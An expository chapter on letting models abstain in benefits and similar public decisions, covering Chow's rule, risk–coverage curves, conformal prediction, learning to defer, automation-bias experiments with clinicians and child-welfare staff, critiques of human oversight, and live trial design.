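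The researchers at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the corrected solutions agreed with Astra. This is evidence against one kind of leakage, because a model that had copied the experts' answers would have copied their mistakes. Chandra and colleagues still cannot rule out leakage, since some of the experts used AI tools to solve their problems.

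A benefits office should likewise reopen cases where a strong model's predictions differ from the records, because the records may be wrong. It also needs to recheck a random sample of the other cases, because correcting test labels only where they differ from the predictions can raise the model's score but never lower it.

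## Letting the model abstain

A model that passes all these checks will still be unsure about some applications. An office can have the model abstain on these and have staff review them instead. How unsure the model should be before it abstains depends on how much work a review takes and how much harm a mistake does.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a review costs the invented office €50 and a wrong decision costs €1,000, counting the harm to the applicant. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, acting on it costs $(1-p)$ × €1,000 on average. Abstaining is cheaper when

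$$1-p > \frac{\text{cost of a review}}{\text{cost of a wrong decision}} = \frac{50}{1000} = 0.05$$

so the model should abstain whenever its confidence is below 95%. This is Chow's rule. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, credits C. K. Chow with formalising the trade-off between errors and rejected cases in 1970.

The rule works only if confidence matches the true chance of being right. If the model's answers with confidence above 95% are right only 80% of the time, mistakes cost an average of €200 per answer, four times the price of the review each should have had. Over 1,000 such applications, the office expects mistakes to cost less than €50,000, but they cost €200,000. Filtering hard cases out of the training data can cause this overconfidence, as it did with the Brazilian referral model.

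Reviewers also make mistakes. If they are wrong 2% of the time, a review costs €50 + €20 = €70 on average, and the threshold drops to 93%. The two kinds of wrong decision may also have different costs. Suppose wrongly refusing someone costs €1,000, wrongly paying someone costs €200, and reviewers are always right. The office should then refuse automatically only above a score of 0.95, because (1 − 0.95) × €1,000 = €50, and pay automatically only below 0.25, because 0.25 × €200 = €50. Staff review everything in between.

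### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of cases the model decides, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. For $N$ cases and a confidence threshold $\tau$,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{cases with confidence} \ge \tau}{N}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{wrong answers with confidence} \ge \tau}{\text{cases with confidence} \ge \tau}$$

Each threshold gives one point on a risk–coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage. At the far right, the model decides every case, so its selective risk is its ordinary error rate. Raising the threshold moves the point to the left, and if the model is usually less confident when it is wrong, selective risk also falls. A flat curve means that the model's confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

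Doku measured such a curve on 10,000 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, a collection of US patient records. The model assigned each stay to one of 12 care pathways, as a first step in deciding whether to authorise treatment.

| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 65.2% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 35.7% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 13.6% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 7.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 1.4% |

With the invented office's costs, the decisions made at a threshold of 0.8 would cost €70 each on average, more than a review costs. Only the decisions in the last row would save money. They cover about 90 stays and would cut a review bill of €500,000 by about €3,200. Abstention made this model safe enough to use on some cases, but the saving is so small that the model is hardly worth using.

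Selective risk is the average error rate on the cases a model decides, so it can make a confidence threshold look better than it is. If the model is wrong on 3% of those cases overall but on 15% of the least confident tenth, that tenth should still go to staff.

Selective risk is also hard to interpret unless the model's coverage is known. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about, so a fair comparison requires the same coverage for both models.

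### Why real curves fall short of the ideal

If a model is right about 80% of all cases, the best possible abstention would remove exactly the other 20%. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure real models against this ideal. For a model with overall accuracy $a$, the highest possible accuracy at coverage $c$ is

$$\overline{\text{acc}}(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}$$

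The hospital model predicted 34.8% of stays correctly. If it had ranked all its correct predictions above its wrong ones, it could have decided 23% of stays without a mistake and abstained on the rest. In fact, more than a third of its predictions were wrong when it decided that share of stays.

Some of this gap is impossible to close. In the earlier appeals example, the formula gives perfect accuracy up to 70% coverage, but no threshold can raise accuracy above 70%, because every prediction has the same 70% chance of being right. Rabanser and Papernot list four further causes: a model too simple for the task, a poor ranking of cases by confidence, too few test cases, and a group of practical problems that includes distribution shift. In their tests of distribution shift, the gap grew on pictures with added distortions and on cancer images from a different hospital.

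Recalibration that keeps cases in the same order of confidence does little to close the gap. In an experiment with pictures in 100 classes, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged, while averaging five separately trained networks narrowed it most. The benefit of averaging may not carry over to benefit records, since Malinin and colleagues saw hardly any such gain with boosted trees.

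Calibration still matters for Chow's rule because it determines whether a 95% threshold puts the office at the right point on the curve set by the ranking.

A correction can also change how the model's answers rank by confidence if it treats the two possible answers differently. Platt scaling lowered the invented office's top scores from about 0.90 to 0.40. For the 300 applications with those scores, the model's answer changes from "error" with 90% confidence to "no error" with 60%, the lowest confidence for any application. A confidence threshold of 0.8 used to let these applications through but now sends them to staff.

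### When a higher threshold makes things worse

Raising the threshold removes a band of cases from those the model decides. If the model was more accurate on that band than on the cases above it, accuracy on the remaining cases falls. Under Doku's theorem, accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if, and only if, the model is no more accurate on any band of confidence than on the cases above it combined. An office can check this by sorting held-out cases into confidence bands and comparing accuracy. The hospital data met the condition, with accuracy rising from 23% in the lowest of five bands to 94% in the highest.

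The theorem is simple, as Doku acknowledges, and the more useful part of the paper is about why the condition fails. Doku trained models to predict film ratings and had them abstain from the least certain predictions. Doku measured confidence by how many past ratings the film or the user had. One test used new users, and another used ratings made later than those in the training data. The table gives the typical size of the error, in stars.

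| Ratings left out | New users, confidence from past ratings | Later ratings, confidence from past ratings | Later ratings, confidence from agreement among five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.024 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.008 |
| 15% | 1.021 | 1.028 | 1.003 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 | 1.001 |

Counting past ratings worked for new users, where the difficulty was a lack of data. It failed on later ratings, where tastes may have changed, and using the count to choose which 25% to abstain on did more harm than choosing at random. Agreement among five models was a much better guide, though results did not improve at every step. The differences are small, but a benefits office could have the same problem. After a change in the rules on savings, it may have thousands of old records for the applicants whose outcomes have changed most.

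A check can also fail because the confidence score is badly built. In advertising data, a hand-tuned score put more buyers in its low-confidence group (9.3%) than in its middle one (6.9%). A logistic regression on the same features restored the right order.

### Setting the threshold, or training the model to abstain

Many offices will start from the number of cases their staff can review. If staff can review 200 of every 1,000 applications, the target coverage is 80%. The usual method, described in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025), is to sort the model's confidences on held-out cases and set the threshold at the matching percentile, here the 20th. Alternatively, an office can fix the highest selective risk it will accept and choose the threshold that gives the most coverage within that limit.

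Held-out results are uncertain too. If the model decides 300 held-out cases and gets 9 wrong, its measured selective risk is 3%, but the true risk could plausibly be between 1.4% and 5.6%. An office that tries 50 thresholds and keeps the best one is also likely to have picked one that scored well partly by chance, so it should test that threshold on fresh cases.

A threshold of this kind sits outside the model, and whoever uses the model can change it at any time. Developers can instead train a model to abstain by making "I don't know" one of its possible answers, which it learns to give from the training examples. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for a language model that chooses among listed options. An office can use both methods. On one benchmark sample, 58% of the largest GLiDE model's predictions had confidence above 0.9, and 97.3% of those were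 right. A threshold of 0.9 would thus have given 58% coverage and a selective risk of 2.7%.

Training a model to abstain builds the costs into the model. TruthRL, a training method for language models, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. To match the invented office's 95% threshold, a wrong answer would have to lose 19 points. If the price of a review changed, the office would have to retrain the model. Retraining may not work, because Zhang and colleagues found that TruthRL's coverage barely changed when they retrained with different rewards for abstaining.

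They also tried training models only to answer correctly and adding a threshold afterwards. Across three language models and three sets of factual questions, this gave an average error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's at the same coverage, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other methods. The advantage over TruthRL is small, with 17 wins in 27 comparisons, and trivia questions are very different from benefit claims. But a threshold that managers can see and change is easier to govern, and here it did not reduce accuracy.

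### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers, and it comes with a guarantee that holds even if the model is overconfident. The basic version works like this:

1. Take held-out cases that the model did not train on. Give each one a strangeness score, which is one minus the probability the model gave to the recorded label.
2. Choose the share of errors to allow, $\alpha$.
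3. Sort the $n$ strangeness scores from low to high and take the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. This is the cutoff.
4. For a new case, work out the strangeness of every possible label and keep each label that does not exceed the cutoff.
5. Act on the answer if exactly one label remains. Otherwise, pass the case to a person.

Suppose nine held-out applications have strangeness scores of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90, and the office allows 20% errors. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, the cutoff is the eighth-lowest score, 0.60, and the set includes any label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.40. If the model gives a new application a 0.10 chance of error, only "no error" qualifies and the model decides. If it gives a 0.45 chance, both labels qualify and the model abstains. With a lower cutoff, such as 0.30, neither label would qualify in the second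 case, so the set would be empty and the application would also go to staff.

If the new application comes from the same population as the nine old ones, its true label's strangeness is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are ranked. In eight of those places it does not exceed the cutoff, so the set is guaranteed to contain the true label at least 80% of the time. An overconfident model produces more held-out cases with high strangeness, which raises the cutoff and makes the sets larger. Researchers call the share of sets that contain the true label "coverage", but "capture rate" is clearer because "coverage" can be confused with the share of cases a model decides.

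This argument supports only an average capture rate across all applicants, not a rate for each one. An average of 90% could mean 95% for nine-tenths of applicants and 45% for the rest. To promise 90% to one foster carer, the office would need many held-out cases just like hers. The guarantee also applies to the label that reviewers would record, even if that label is wrong, and it no longer holds if the population changes.

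The guarantee also does not apply to the cases the model decides by itself, so an office would be wrong to read "90% guaranteed" as "at most 10% of automatic decisions are wrong." Suppose the model produces a set of possible labels for each of 1,000 applications, and 90% of the sets contain the true label. If 600 of the sets contain both labels, those 600 cannot miss the true one, so all 100 misses are among the other 400. If each of those 400 sets has a single label, the model is wrong on 25% of the cases it decides.

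### Rare outcomes and the price of review

Conformal prediction with one cutoff can fail on rare outcomes. In the invented office's 10,000 applications, the prediction sets could include the correct label for 9,000 of the 9,700 sound applications and none of the 300 faulty ones, and would still reach 90% overall. The class-specific version, also called Mondrian, avoids this by computing one cutoff from held-out faulty applications and another from held-out sound ones, so that the 90% guarantee applies to each kind separately.

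In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) compared the two versions on 15 tabular datasets, on subjects from credit default to truck failures. In each dataset, one class was rarer. They used seven kinds of model and a target of 90%, and set a penalty of 1 for a false alarm and 10 for a missed case.

| Method | Rare cases captured | Cases passed to a person | Average cost per case |
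|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary threshold set by the two costs | 80.0% | 0% | 0.340 |
| Conformal, one cutoff | 30.5% | 12.5% | 0.413 |
| Conformal, class-specific | 92.2% | 38.3% | 0.143 |
| Class-specific, with cost control | 97.7% | 71.9% | 0.021 |

Class-specific cutoffs consistently produce large improvements on rare cases. Gradient-boosted models captured under 1% of truck failures with a single cutoff, and 89.8% with class-specific cutoffs.

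The costs are less convincing. The cost-controlled method passes on 71.9% of cases, so it can cost as little as 0.021 per case only if reviews are almost free. If a missed case costs €1,000, a false alarm €100 and a review €50, each review adds 0.5 units. If the table leaves out review costs, adding them raises the class-specific method's cost to 0.143 + 0.383 × 0.5 = 0.335, about the same as the ordinary threshold's 0.340, and the cost-controlled method's to 0.381, which is worse. Singh and colleagues report a cost of 0.313 for the cost-controlled method at this review price, a saving of 39% over the ordinary threshold. But they put the threshold's cost at 0.510 in that comparison, and against the table's figure the saving is only 8%.

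These averages also don't account for reviewers' mistakes. Singh and colleagues estimate that, under their standard costs, there are still savings as long as reviewers are wrong less than 18% of the time. The number of staff limits how many cases the model can pass on. If 1,000 applications arrive each week and the model passes 383 to six reviewers who can each handle 60, the backlog will grow by 23 cases a week.

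Class-specific guarantees also have weaknesses when an outcome is rare. A 90% target allows the prediction sets for 970 of the invented office's 9,700 sound applications to leave out "no error". Many of those sets could contain only "error", and since only 300 applications are faulty, most automatic findings of error could be false. The office could avoid this by automating only "no error" answers and sending every "error" answer to staff. It also needs enough faulty cases to set the cutoff. Singh and colleagues advise using other methods with fewer than 50 cases, and the office would have 60 if it held back a fifth of its 300.

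### Who benefits from abstention

Abstention can raise accuracy for most people but do little for those the model already serves worst. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested abstention in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), using five image and text tasks in which a misleading pattern made models fail on some groups. In a task that involved judging how two sentences relate, having the model answer only half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. In a task that involved classifying hair colour, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the model abstained more.

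The invented office's 20 foster carers are an example. The model scores all of them 0.9, but only two made an error. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, the model abstains on doubtful cases from other groups but still decides all 20 carers' applications, 18 of them wrongly. Jones and colleagues prove a general result for groups whose confidence scores, counted as negative when the model is wrong, follow a symmetric, roughly bell-shaped pattern. In such a group, abstaining more raises accuracy if the model starts out right more than half the time and lowers it if the model is right less often than that. Average accuracy hides this difference between groups, so an office has to draw a separate risk–coverage curve for each one.

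One remedy is to retrain the model before adding a threshold. Jones and colleagues did this, minimising the highest loss of any group, and abstention then helped the worst-served group in every task. This method needs group labels for the training data, which a benefits office may not have for foster carers.

Lenders and colleagues instead change what triggers abstention. Their system looks for groups that the model treats differently from otherwise similar people, then compares each suspect prediction with the outcomes of similar individuals inside and outside a favoured group. If the prediction looks unfair, the system passes the case to a person, with the reason for suspicion, even when the model is confident. This could flag the foster carers' cases, provided someone had recorded fostering as a characteristic to check. But when a prediction looks both unfair and uncertain, the system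 reverses it without human review. A public office would do better to send those cases to staff too.

A model can also abstain too often on a small group because it has few records of such people. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes judging small groups by the broader groups they belong to, and abstaining only when the evidence rules out every consistent answer. This would spare small groups many reviews, but it could go wrong when a small group differs from those broader groups and there are too few records to prove it.

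People whose cases go to human review more often may be worse or better off, depending on the review. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes abstention as a two-track process in which some people get quick, consistent decisions with the model's help, while others wait longer and depend on the judgement of whichever official they get. If the model abstains on 40% of foster carers but 10% of other applicants, carers are four times as likely to face the longer wait. But a carer whom the model would have wrongly refused is better off waiting for a review.

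Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show officials every prediction and put a warning on the doubtful ones, an approach they call selective friction. They consider this safer under UK discrimination law, but are uncertain whether it leads to better decisions. That depends on what people do with the cases and warnings they receive.

### Abstention as a way to deny service

An institution could also abuse abstention. Rabanser shows that someone who controls a model can make it seem uncertain about chosen people while keeping its overall accuracy high. The institution would then put their cases in a slow queue or ask for more documents, and could describe this as caution. Since these people would not have received a refusal, they might have nothing to appeal against.

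Rabanser proposes audits that compare the model's confidence with its accuracy on a set of reference cases. If a model reports 55% confidence on a group of cases and is right about 95% of them, someone should have to explain the difference. A cryptographic proof lets the institution show that it ran the calculation honestly on its real model without handing the model over. The reference cases must include people like those affected, so the institution should not choose those cases itself.

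An honest mistake in training could produce the same pattern, so the audit alone cannot establish intent. A public body could make both problems easier to spot by publishing, for each group, how often its model abstains, how long the people affected wait, and how many of them get what they applied for.

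## Passing uncertain cases to people

When a model passes cases to staff, the office's error rate depends on their mistakes as well as the model's:

$$\text{system error} = c \times r + (1-c) \times h$$

Here $c$ is coverage, $r$ is selective risk, and $h$ is the staff's error rate on the deferred cases.

Suppose the invented office's model decides 80% of 10,000 applications and gets 2% of them wrong, while staff decide the rest and get 25% wrong. The system's error rate is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.066, or 6.6%. Staff make 500 of the 660 mistakes, although they decide a fifth of the applications.

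Even trained staff can have an error rate of 25% on these applications, because many applications that are hard for a model are also hard for people. If the office had tested its staff on ordinary applications and found an error rate of 5%, it would expect a system error of 2.6%. So the office has to measure $h$ on the cases that staff will receive.

It also has to know how the model would have done on those cases. If the model would have got 35% of them wrong, letting it decide every case would give a system error of 8.6%, so deferral reduces errors. If it would have got only 20% wrong, the system error without deferral would be 5.6%, and passing these cases to staff increases errors.

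### Workload and queues

In this example, staff receive 2,000 applications. Ten caseworkers who each decide eight a day would need 25 working days.

Two models with nearly the same accuracy can require very different amounts of human review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records and calculated how much review each would need to reach a set level of reliability. On their own, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 72.5%. Reaching 76% would require people to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Sonnet 5. Over 10,000 cases, using Sonnet 5 would save the ten caseworkers 12 working days. These figures apply only to the kind of review policy the researchers tested.

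A backlog also makes each further deferral more harmful, because the next applicant waits longer. With a fixed confidence threshold, a system defers the same cases however long the backlog is. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies systems that adjust how often they defer as experts become busier.

### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold uses only the model's chance of being right. Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018 and Mozannar and Sontag developed in 2020, also estimates the person's chance of being right on each kind of case.

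This example uses 1,000 applications of three kinds. As in the last section, a wrong decision costs €1,000 and a review costs €50. Caseworkers judge applications well when the applicant rents from a relative, because they can phone the landlord.

| Kind of application | Number | Model wrong | Caseworkers wrong | Cost if model decides | Cost if caseworker decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular wages | 600 | 2% | 4% | €20 | €90 |
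| Self-employed income | 200 | 30% | 35% | €300 | €400 |
| Home rented from a relative | 200 | 15% | 2% | €150 | €70 |

If staff have time for 200 cases, a confidence threshold sends them the self-employed applicants, for whom the model's confidence is lowest. Staff make 70 mistakes on these cases, while the model makes 30 on people who rent from relatives and 12 on everyone else. The total is 112, ten more than if the model had decided every case. If staff instead decide the cases of people who rent from relatives, they make 4 mistakes, while the model makes 60 on the self-employed and 12 on everyone else, for a total of 76.

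The ideal rule gives each case to whichever decision-maker has the lowest expected cost. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, write the rule in a form equivalent to

$$r^*(x) = \arg\min_j \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss of } j \mid x\big] + \beta_j \Big)$$

where $x$ is the case's features, $j$ is a possible decision-maker and $\beta_j$ is the fee for consulting them. To learn this rule, a program needs past cases with both the true outcome and the decision each person made. Some methods add the rule to a finished model. Others train the two together, so that the model can concentrate on cases that people find difficult.

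Many offices lack suitable records for training a program to decide which cases to pass to caseworkers. If the recorded "true outcome" is just the caseworker's own decision, caseworkers will seem to be right every time, and the program will learn to defer to them far too often. The office would need a sample of cases that a second, more careful reviewer had checked. It would also need to update the rule for passing on cases as staff leave or improve.

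Montreuil and colleagues extend the method so that it also chooses what extra information to obtain for the person. Suppose a €10 payroll query would cut caseworkers' error rate on self-employed applicants from 35% to 10%. The expected cost of a review would fall from €400 to €160, made up of €100 for errors, €50 for the review itself and €10 for the query. This is less than the model's €300, so these cases should now go to staff. The query is worth buying because it prevents €250 of expected harm. The researchers tested their training method on a fact-checking dataset and on a task that involved paying for sensitive information, so its value for public decisions is unknown.

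FALCON, a system described in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), allows for tiredness when it passes cases to people. Most earlier methods assume that a person is equally accurate all day. The paper cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 was typical. FALCON considers how many cases a person has already handled before passing on another, and keeps the person's total workload within set limits. On four image datasets, it was more accurate than earlier methods at the same coverage, but the people were simulated. One simulated person started at 80% accuracy, improved to 95% and then declined towards 50%. A real caseworker's accuracy may change differently over the day, so an office would have to measure it.

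### An experiment with 259 clinicians

Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. It can lead to commission errors, in which people act on a false alarm, and omission errors, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Deferral should prevent both by hiding predictions that are likely to be wrong. Studies of deferral often assume that people then decide as they would have without the machine.

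Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, 2025). Each clinician read nine short cases from a set of 45 based on real hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of the three, and the clinicians decided whether to give the standard treatment for each condition.

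The clinicians worked on the first three cases without AI. For the other six, 125 randomly assigned clinicians saw all of a model's predictions, and the other 134 saw a version that withheld predictions likely to do harm. In place of a withheld prediction, the second group saw the message "the model defers to you". Before they could continue, they had to confirm that the message gave no hint about whether the patient had the condition.

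The main results cover 28 of the model's 135 predictions, nearly all of them wrong.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Necessary treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Showing clinicians incorrect predictions clearly did harm. Withholding those predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to about its original level, but clinicians still missed more necessary treatments than they had without AI (42% versus 31%, a statistically significant difference). Accuracy also fell from 62% to 55%, though that drop could be due to chance.

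Some clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient did not have the condition, despite the earlier check. They could still see predictions for the other conditions, which may have drawn their attention away from the one without a prediction. Missed treatments rose mostly among clinicians who had never used such tools at work, from 30% to 43%, compared with a rise from 35% to 37% among those who had. The study was too small to compare these groups formally, and the experienced users were also older and more often fully trained doctors.

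The experiment has other limits. Clinicians typically spent about 20 minutes on the whole survey, and no patient depended on their answers. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness might explain part of the change from that baseline, though not the difference between the two randomly assigned groups. The researchers also chose which predictions to withhold by checking them against the known diagnoses, then withheld a few correct ones too to make the selection imperfect. A real system has to rely on something like the model's confidence, so it would still show clinicians some confident mistakes.

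The experiment gives a benefits office a reason to measure $h$ after deferral begins, because testing staff without a model might underestimate how many faulty applications they would miss once deferral is in use. DWP does not tell staff when a model has sent them a case, which might avoid this problem but also leaves them without a warning that the case is unusual.

### Child-welfare staff with the wrong scores

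A fault in a live system let researchers study whether officials notice mistakes in decisions about real families. Staff on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a model has given most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. If it predicts a very high risk that a child will be removed from home, the system flags the report, and staff need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

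The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so staff had seen some incorrect scores, though most of these were close to the correct ones. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done.

Staff often noticed when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers accepted the family for services in more than half of the investigated reports whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated reports in the same range.

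Staff were less good at ignoring false alarms. They investigated 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those flagged by mistake. If they had ignored the mistaken flags, they would probably have investigated a share of those reports closer to the overall rate of about 45%, though wrongly flagged families may still have had above-average risks.

In a later analysis, also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the same researchers (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) allowed for differences between staff, months and types of allegation. Staff again corrected scores that were too low, but they showed a slight automation bias when they needed a supervisor's approval to ignore the model. A mistaken flag roughly doubled the odds of an investigation, although this estimate is very uncertain. Racial and socioeconomic disparities were much smaller in the staff's decisions than they would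 have been if the model had decided alone.

The fault did not affect reports at random, so other differences between the families could explain some of these results. A "correct" score is only the one the model would have given with the right data, and it may still have been a poor guide to a child's safety.

### Why the two groups did differently

The Allegheny staff had information that could expose the mistake, because they heard the caller's account and could open the county's records, which still contained the history that the faulty queries had missed. They had also learned to make these decisions before the model existed. The clinicians had the patient's history, test results and chest X-ray, but the model had used much of the same information. Their cases were also hard, since clinicians made the wrong treatment decision 38% of the time without any AI.

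The Allegheny results suggest that people can correct a model's data errors when they have a separate source to check. They do not show that staff would do well on cases a model had declined to decide, because the Allegheny staff saw a score and could disagree with it. Clinicians in the deferral group, by contrast, saw no prediction for the condition in question.

Officials can also pay too little attention to a model. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of staff discussing 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado. Some teams, chosen at random, saw a risk score after reaching an initial decision. When the score did not match their decision, they usually explained it away, for example by saying it relied too much on a family's past. The researchers found only two decisions that changed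 because of a score.

Asking people to decide before they see a model's score is a common suggestion for reducing automation bias, but in Douglas County it may have left the model with almost no influence. Staff also called mid-range scores, which indicated neither very high nor very low risk, "useless". The study did not track what happened to the children, so it does not show whether staff were wrong to ignore the scores. It covers one county soon after the tool was introduced, and staff knew that researchers were recording them.

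### The case against relying on human oversight

Many governments let officials use risky models if a person oversees each decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies and argues that they can make matters worse.

Green's argument starts from evidence that people are poor at spotting a model's mistakes. London police officers, for example, believed facial recognition matches were correct about three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the US often overrode advice to release defendants, and some were harsher on Black than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations of a model's output can even increase people's trust in wrong answers. Green also points out that offices often adopt a model because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check it.

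A rule that requires human oversight gives false reassurance if the oversight does not work. An office can answer criticism of a bad model by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and can blame that official when something goes wrong. After facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation". Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

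De-Arteaga and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from Allegheny. Any model will make some mistakes, and if the county had let this one decide automatically, nobody would have been there to correct its faulty scores. Green mentions their finding but gives more weight to the many studies in which people did badly.

Two earlier examples give Green's argument some support. Staff involvement did not stop HMRC from suspending Child Benefit for thousands of eligible families, and doctors did little to correct the racial bias in the US hospital scores based on health costs. Human oversight can work in the right conditions, as it did in Allegheny, so an office should have to show that those conditions exist before it counts oversight as a safeguard.

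Even good oversight would not fully answer Green's objection. It can correct individual decisions, but it cannot justify using a model for an unfair purpose, and may make such a model harder to challenge. Green therefore wants agencies to explain publicly why they need a model, give evidence that people can oversee it, and get public approval before using it. This would place responsibility on the leaders who choose the system, but it would take time, and an office might keep making poor decisions without a model while it waited.

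### Conditions that help people catch mistakes

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that overseers need to understand when something is wrong and have the power to act. Without that power, oversight creates an illusion of control. No study described here varied all the conditions likely to matter separately, but the results suggest what an office should provide.

Staff need enough time to examine each case. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complicated tasks made people rely more on automated advice. Caseworkers in the invented office have a little under an hour for each deferred application. If managers cut the team from ten to four but still wanted to finish in 25 days, each person would have to decide 20 cases a day, spending about 22 minutes on each.

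The time staff spend on uncertain cases is most useful if they can consult something other than the model's own data. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes how a caseworker using Avola, a Dutch decision-support tool, could wrongly deny someone benefits if official records were out of date and the caseworker did not notice. Rereading the records would not reveal the mistake, but calling the claimant might. In *Fault Lines* (2026), a UK public-sector worker describes a social worker who asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that the summary said something completely different. She caught the mistake because she read the summary and knew what the assessment should say.

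Staff have to be able to disagree with the model in practice, not just under the rules. In Allegheny, they needed approval to reject a flag but not to follow it, which made following it easier. An office could instead have supervisors check a random sample of all decisions, so that agreeing with the model takes as much work as disagreeing.

The evidence that feedback helps is more indirect. Clinicians who had used similar tools before seemed to cope better with deferral, perhaps because they had learned when such tools fail. In Douglas County, staff had three hours of training, but some still wrongly thought that parents' criminal records affected the score. Regular reports on how cases turned out might have corrected such beliefs and shown staff when their own judgement was better or worse than the model's.

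If the model decides all the easy applications, new caseworkers will see only difficult ones and may never learn what an ordinary application looks like. Sending them some easy applications would help, but it would increase the workload.

How often staff disagree with the model is a poor test of these arrangements, because staff may disagree when the model is right. The office could instead ask experienced reviewers to recheck a random 200 of the 2,000 deferred applications without seeing the original decisions. If they found 50 mistakes, the estimate of $h$ would be 25%, with a plausible range of about 19% to 31%. With the model's error rate still at 2%, the system error would lie between 5.4% and 7.8%.

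## Trials on live cases before a model is used

A model's error rate can change when the system goes live, and so can that of the staff who work with it. Before the model affects anyone, an office can measure both rates by having the model and caseworkers assess the same new applications separately.

### One set of cases, two assessments

Suppose the invented office runs such a trial on 2,000 new applications:

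1. It freezes the model and its threshold, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results.
2. The model scores each application on arrival, using only what the office knows that day. Caseworkers do not see the score.
3. Caseworkers screen the same applications in the usual way and record which ones they would investigate.
4. Separate reviewers examine every application that either side flagged, and a random fifth of the rest, without knowing who flagged what.

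| Flagged by | Applications | Reviewed | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Model only | 60 | 60 | 15 |
| Caseworkers only | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| Neither | 1,820 | 364 | 3 |

Each application in the random fifth represents five, so the three errors in the last row suggest about 15 errors among all 1,820 applications, and about 58 in total. The model caught 35 of these 58 errors (60%) with 100 flags, while the caseworkers caught 28 (48%) with 120.

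The model and the caseworkers both flagged 40 of the applications, so the comparison depends on those that only one of them flagged. The model alone caught 15 errors and the caseworkers alone caught 8. If the two were equally good at finding errors, chance would still produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The evidence on false alarms is stronger. The model alone wrongly flagged 45 people and the caseworkers alone 72, a gap that chance would produce less than one time in fifty. The model would probably spare some people a needless investigation, but the office would need a larger trial to learn whether it finds more errors.

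Old records could not fill in this table, because they contain outcomes mostly for applications that caseworkers chose to investigate. They would show little about the 60 that only the model flagged or the 1,820 that neither the model nor the caseworkers flagged. They can also contain fields that were filled in only after the decision.

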